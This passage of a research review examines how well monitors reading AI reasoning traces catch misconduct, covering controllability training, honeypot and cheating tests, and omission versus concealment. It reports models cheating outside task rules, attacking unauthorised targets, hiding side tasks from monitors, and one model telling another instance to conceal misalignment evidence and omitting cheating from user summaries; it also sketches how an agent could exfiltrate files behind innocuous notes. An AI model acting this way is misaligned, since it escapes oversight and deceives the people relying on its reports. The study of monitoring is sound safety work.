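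Greater control can also make a model easier to monitor. When the researchers asked the trained model to state openly what had influenced it, monitorability rose to about the original model's level on one test and above it on another, so the model could still write revealing reasoning. Yong and colleagues caution that this does not show that asking is a reliable defence against a model that wants to deceive its monitor, since such a model could ignore the request.

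### Tasks that remained hard to hide

Training lowered monitorability much less when the side task required written reasoning. To find such tasks, the researchers had the trained model answer physics questions 20 times each without a chain of thought. They kept 75 questions that it never got right and 50 that it got right at least once. Without an instruction to hide, the trained model's monitorability was 0.16 below the original's on the questions it could answer directly, but only 0.07 below on those that seemed to need written reasoning. The instruction to hide lowered monitorability further on short traces, but monitorability approached its maximum as the traces got longer.

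The real difference between the two kinds of question may be larger than measured. Some of the 75 questions may not have needed written reasoning, since a model with a 14% chance of answering a question directly would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Some of the 50 may have needed it, because the model could have guessed the right answer once.

Hidden programming problems gave similar results. Competition problems remained easy to monitor, and on a set of practical coding tasks the trained model hid its work mainly when its reasoning was short.

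Monitorability was also higher in longer agent runs. Yong and colleagues gave Kimi-K2.6, another open model, the same kind of training and tested it in 17 SHADE-Arena environments, where it had to use tools over many turns. Without an instruction to hide, monitorability approached 1 in the longest runs. The instruction reduced it mainly in short runs. A model can reveal the side task at any turn, so even a small risk per turn adds up. If each turn had a 5% chance of a revealing remark, 60% of ten-turn runs would contain none, but only 13% of 40-turn runs would. This assumes that slips are independent, which they probably aren't.

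However, the researchers could not control run length, and the longer runs may have involved different tasks. The original model also seldom completed a side task in a short run, which leaves few short runs to compare with the trained model's. Still, the results agree with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had more opportunities to mention its side task by mistake in longer traces.

### Practice that developers did not intend

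Nishimura-Gasparian thinks leading developers are unlikely to train models specifically to control their reasoning. But if 240 examples make a difference, unintended training pressure could too. This may have happened at OpenAI, where controllability rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why.

OpenAI found in March 2026 that further training made models' reasoning less controllable, but in November Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can make it more controllable, as can data written by other models. Their study also covered a model's initial training on large amounts of text and the design of the network.

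Yong and colleagues cite evidence that when OpenAI trained "student" models on reasoning traces from a more controllable "teacher", the students became more controllable.

Developers commonly train new models on text from older ones, so a model could acquire this skill without any practice designed to teach it. The effect might build up if each generation learned from the traces of the one before, though this is speculation. In any case, evaluators can't assume that a student model has the same limits as the model it started from, so they would need to repeat the evasion test after the student is trained on another model's traces, even if those traces contained only correct mathematics.

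Both findings concern controllability, which Pachocki and colleagues treat only as an imperfect stand-in for monitorability. But Van Deventer and colleagues cite evidence that controllability predicts which models will obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. That evidence and the results from Yong and colleagues make it hard to dismiss rising controllability as just better obedience to formatting instructions.

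### Whether the need for written reasoning limits the risk

The difficulty of hiding physics and programming problems fits OpenAI's argument from its tests of Astra. The model could deliberately give wrong answers without revealing this in its reasoning, but it never got a hidden mathematics problem past a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions. In the system card, OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to misconduct a model can commit without a chain of thought.

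If this is right, evaluators could avoid many of the problems with instructed tests. They could measure which harmful tasks a model can do with its reasoning switched off, and assume that a monitor could see its reasoning on the rest. Refusals and announcements would matter less because evaluators would not have to persuade the model to hide anything. Under-elicitation would still be possible, because a better prompt might enable the model to do more tasks without reasoning.

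One critic of the system card objects that a task can require written reasoning without requiring anything incriminating in it. For example, an agent that intends to copy confidential files out of a company might note which folders are largest, when the backups run and how fast the network is. These notes would suit an ordinary maintenance job, and the agent could use them for the theft without writing down its purpose.

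OpenAI's mathematics tests could not rule this out, because the working for a mathematics problem has no legitimate use in a software project. The physics tests by Yong and colleagues come slightly closer to doing so, because the visible task was also a science question, but working out one problem still doesn't help with the other. The medical experiments by Bürger and colleagues support the objection more directly, because a fact about the patient influenced the diagnosis without appearing in reasoning that the model needed anyway.

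Harmless-looking notes might not be enough for a complicated plan, though. The agent would also have to make some choices that make sense only in light of its purpose. If it never wrote the purpose down, it would have to work from it silently at every stage, and a longer plan would bring more chances of a slip. A monitor that reads actions could still notice the files leaving, whatever the notes said.

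Experiments that train models against monitors have had mixed results. In October 2025, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 against two monitors at once, and it did not learn any hidden reasoning that improved its performance on its side task. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reports that open models trained with a monitor in the reward learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while misbehaving, although their internal activity still revealed the misbehavior.

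The need for written reasoning seems to be a good safeguard against a model doing a lot of unrelated work in secret, but a weaker one against misconduct whose written reasoning would look much like that of an honest run. The critic's objection is convincing in the second case. A test could distinguish these cases by using visible and hidden tasks that call for the same notes, such as repairing a program and sabotaging it. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 such hidden tasks unnoticed with its reasoning switched off and 35 with it switched on. The extra 15 would suggest that its notes helped it complete the hidden tasks without revealing them.

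The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. Pachocki and colleagues found that models do better without a chain of thought when the base model, the model as it stands after initial training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

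A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction tends to make a model more capable in general.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence of a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the finished models can do without writing out their reasoning. This doesn't show that better prediction causes the improvement, since newer models differ in other ways too. Changes to the network can also contribute. For example, draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps before it has to write anything down.

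A limit based on written reasoning therefore has to be measured again for each new model. Developers may be able to preserve some of it by choosing a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger one that writes little. According to Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that the smaller model can sometimes do as well and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. This could raise costs and slow answers for a company handling millions of requests.

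## Concealment observed without an instruction to conceal

Besides adding hints or training to an evasion test, evaluators can remove the instruction to hide and count how often the monitor still misses misconduct. If a model's reasoning leaves out its misconduct when nobody has asked it to hide anything, an instructed test that finds the same model unable to do this must have missed that ability.

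Suppose evaluators use the same tasks and monitor in both conditions. Let m₀ be the share of completed misconduct that the monitor misses without the instruction, m₁ the share it misses with the instruction, and C the share it would miss if the model hid as well as it could. A model at its best does at least as well as it does by accident, so

C ≥ max(m₀, m₁)

If m₀ is larger than m₁, the instructed test understates C by at least m₀ − m₁, whatever the model's reason for leaving something out. That reason still matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, but it is much harder to establish.

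### The honeypot test on GPT-6 Astra

A honeypot is a decoy that looks worth attacking. In OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot test, an agent works on a difficult hacking task with an authorised target, and the decoy is a nearby vulnerable service that it has no permission to attack. OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the decoy and calculated recall only on successful attacks. It varied what Astra knew about the monitor and ran every condition at four levels of reasoning effort.

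| What Astra knew about the monitor | Recall of a monitor that read only the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| That it read the reasoning but not the tool calls or their outputs | Substantially lower |
| The request to evade it | Lower still |

Astra also wrote far less once it had information about the monitor. The successful attacks without written reasoning mentioned earlier came from these runs. A monitor that also read the actions caught every attack.

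The notice about the monitor was the only difference between the first two conditions, so it very probably caused the drop in recall. But Astra was hiding an attack that OpenAI had ordered, which is different from misbehaving and hiding it on its own initiative. The notice was also a hint, because it stated what the monitor couldn't see. A model that is ordered to attack and then given a description of the monitor might reasonably infer that it should stay undetected.

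By contrast, adding a one-sentence notice that someone was monitoring the reasoning barely changed recall in OpenAI's test of deliberate underperformance. This may be because the notice was shorter, or because Astra treats an attack as more incriminating than a wrong answer.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that Astra shortens its reasoning only when it is doing something bad, and calls this strong evidence of consciousness of guilt. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with harmless tasks, but all three honeypot conditions involve an attack. If the notice cut the average trace from 1,000 tokens to 300 on attacks and to 400 on ordinary tasks, most of the shortening would be a general reaction to being watched. If ordinary traces stayed at 950 tokens, the commentary's interpretation would be much more convincing.

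### Cheating that nobody requested

AISI's hacking tests come closer to spontaneous misconduct. A model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking those rules or going outside the task's scope to reach the goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

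The models often left no written reasoning about their cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its own.

Opus 4.7 sets how much it reasons before each action and can skip reasoning entirely. To learn whether skipping it is related to cheating, evaluators would need to know how often the model writes nothing before a permitted action. If that figure is also about 87%, the model is no more likely to skip reasoning when it cheats.

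The true share of silent cheating may be higher than these figures, because AISI found the cases with an automated monitor that read both reasoning and actions, and cheating is probably harder to spot when the reasoning contains no sign of it. If the monitor found 90% of the cases with such signs but only 60% of the silent ones, an observed silent share of 40% would mean a true share of 50%.

AISI does not take cheating as proof of deceptive intent. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, which they may have sincerely believed. A model that thinks an action is allowed has no reason to hide it. In other runs, models wrote that an action might be cheating and then took it anyway, which a monitor could easily have flagged.

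### Omission and deliberate concealment

A model omits something when its reasoning leaves out a fact or aim that influenced what it did. It deliberately conceals something when it leaves out that fact or aim because of who might read the reasoning. The same gap in a trace can come from omission, deliberate concealment, or a model that didn't need to write anything down.

Studies of hints mostly measure omission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open models did not acknowledge a misleading hint in either their reasoning or their answer in 11.8% of the cases where it had influenced them. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials, and in 21.8% when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference well within chance. When asked afterwards, they confirmed seeing the hint 99.4% of the time.

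The study describes this gap as deliberate omission, but its results don't establish that. A model can usually reread the conversation when asked about it, and it can notice a hint without relying on it. If the models had been hiding the hints from a reader, telling them that someone was reading should have made them mention hints less often. It made no measurable difference, which is mild evidence against concealment, unless they already assumed that someone was reading.

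Astra's reasoning is also less revealing than Sol's when OpenAI does nothing to encourage evasion. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, which suggests that Astra leaves out evidence because its traces are short.

The gap remained in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions in which the patient's opinion could sway the answer. There, Astra's answers shifted because of what OpenAI had changed, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Like the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found in Mythos 5's reasoning, this could mislead a monitor. It doesn't show intent, though, since a model may produce a rationale without any record of what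 shifted its answer.

The best evidence of intent to conceal comes from what models write to others. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Forkast reports an AISI finding that in 76% of the cases where Sol actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. In its reasoning, Sol sometimes described a strategy as cheating, then left it out of its summary for the user.

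In those cases the model evidently had the information and withheld it from the user, but a monitor could still see it in the reasoning. Intent is therefore easiest to prove when a model writes it in its reasoning, and evaluators would have much weaker evidence if it did not.

### Whether agents work out that they are watched

In the honeypot test, OpenAI told Astra about the monitor. An agent in ordinary use might have to infer that one exists, for instance when its actions keep failing.

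Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026), in *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, tested this with five models in two simulated workplaces. They told each agent to carry out a harmful side task secretly and assured it, falsely, that the monitor couldn't read its reasoning. When the monitor detected harmful plans, the agent received either an explicit message that the system had blocked it or an unexplained timeout, delay or reversed operation. The agents kept their memory over ten episodes, and the experiment covered 10,000 episodes.

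Another model judged from each agent's reasoning whether the agent suspected that someone was reading its thoughts. Agents seriously considered this possibility in about 2% of episodes, on a simple average of the published results. No agent did so in 31 of the 50 combinations of model, task and cue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for about four-fifths of the total and reached 25% in one combination.

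Jalilifard and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models were better at noticing. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed about 0.3% of the time on average, compared with nearly 9% for the less capable Sonnet 4.5. Some of the agents that noticed changed their behaviour to avoid detection.

The judge could count only suspicions that an agent wrote down, so it would miss an agent that worked out that its reasoning was visible and responded by writing less. The 2% figure may therefore be too low. The agents had also been told to hide the side task, so the study measures whether they would extend that secrecy to their reasoning, not whether they would start hiding things unasked.

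Agents may also learn about monitoring during training. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that models can obscure their reasoning without being told to if they both know about monitoring and can control their reasoning.

### The same influence with and without an instruction

AISI's cheating study had no comparison condition in which models were told to conceal what they did. Duzan and Stickland (2026) included one in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave seven reasoning models tasks containing an irrelevant detail that could sway the answer, such as a note that the author of an essay was the grader's boss. One version of the prompt mentioned the detail in passing, while the other told the model to act on it and hide that it had done so. The monitor, based on GPT-5, knew which detail to look for. The table shows how often the monitor detected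 the influence when a model's behaviour had changed.

| Task | Told to act on the detail and conceal it | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Programming tasks | 94% | 93% |

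On everyday choices, m₀ is 84% and m₁ is 38%. By the earlier formula, the instructed version understated by at least 46 percentage points how much the monitor could miss. The comparison is slightly rough because behaviour did not change in exactly the same runs in both versions.

The prompt in the instructed version also told models to act on the detail, so they had an order to discuss and the monitor had something extra to find. The result therefore doesn't mean that asking models to hide something makes them worse at hiding it. A third version, with the order to act but no request for secrecy, would separate the two effects. The low figure for multiple-choice questions may also be partly noise, because models answered few of those questions correctly and an answer that changed by luck would count as a miss.

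These misses look more like omission than concealment, since the passing detail gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything. When a model had to connect many scattered facts before the detail could affect its choice, detection on a subset of the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. The need for written reasoning helped Duzan and Stickland's monitor, but the monitor still missed about half the cases.

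### Sol and Astra under both kinds of test

The two kinds of evidence conflict for GPT-5.6 Sol. A specialised monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors that Sol tried to hide in OpenAI's multiple-choice test, but 40% of its cheating in AISI's tests left no sign in its reasoning. The tasks and monitors differed, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless.

Both results can be right, because the instructed test measured whether Sol could suppress a plan it had received, while AISI's test measured how often misconduct came with a written plan. An order to do badly gives Sol a plan to discuss before it starts, but a forbidden shortcut in a hacking task may take one command and no discussion. A developer who relied only on the instructed result would expect Sol's reasoning to reveal far more of its misconduct than it does.

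The evidence on Astra is mostly consistent. Astra hides more than Sol when told to, and its reasoning is less revealing by default. The model that Yong and colleagues trained to control its reasoning also became harder to monitor without being told to hide anything.

Uninstructed tests need misconduct to study, which can be rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, evaluators need about 3,000 runs to collect 30 cases. OpenAI had to order the honeypot attack for this reason. Instructed tests can produce as many cases as evaluators want, but the motive comes from the prompt. OpenAI writes that an ideal test of control over reasoning would use models that naturally pursue misaligned goals. Duzan and Stickland similarly call for test models with misalignment trained into their weights.

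A fall in observed misconduct is also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. METR added that if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and used a monitor to judge misconduct from the models' reasoning. It found 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's lower count could be due to missed cases. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch a serious case by Astra as one by Sol, the two models misbehaved equally often.

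That explanation probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in other tests. In simulated office work, OpenAI looked for outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data, and found them at a rate of 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for Sol. Astra seems to behave better than Sol, but the coding results can't show by how much unless OpenAI also measures how much serious misconduct its monitor misses for each model.
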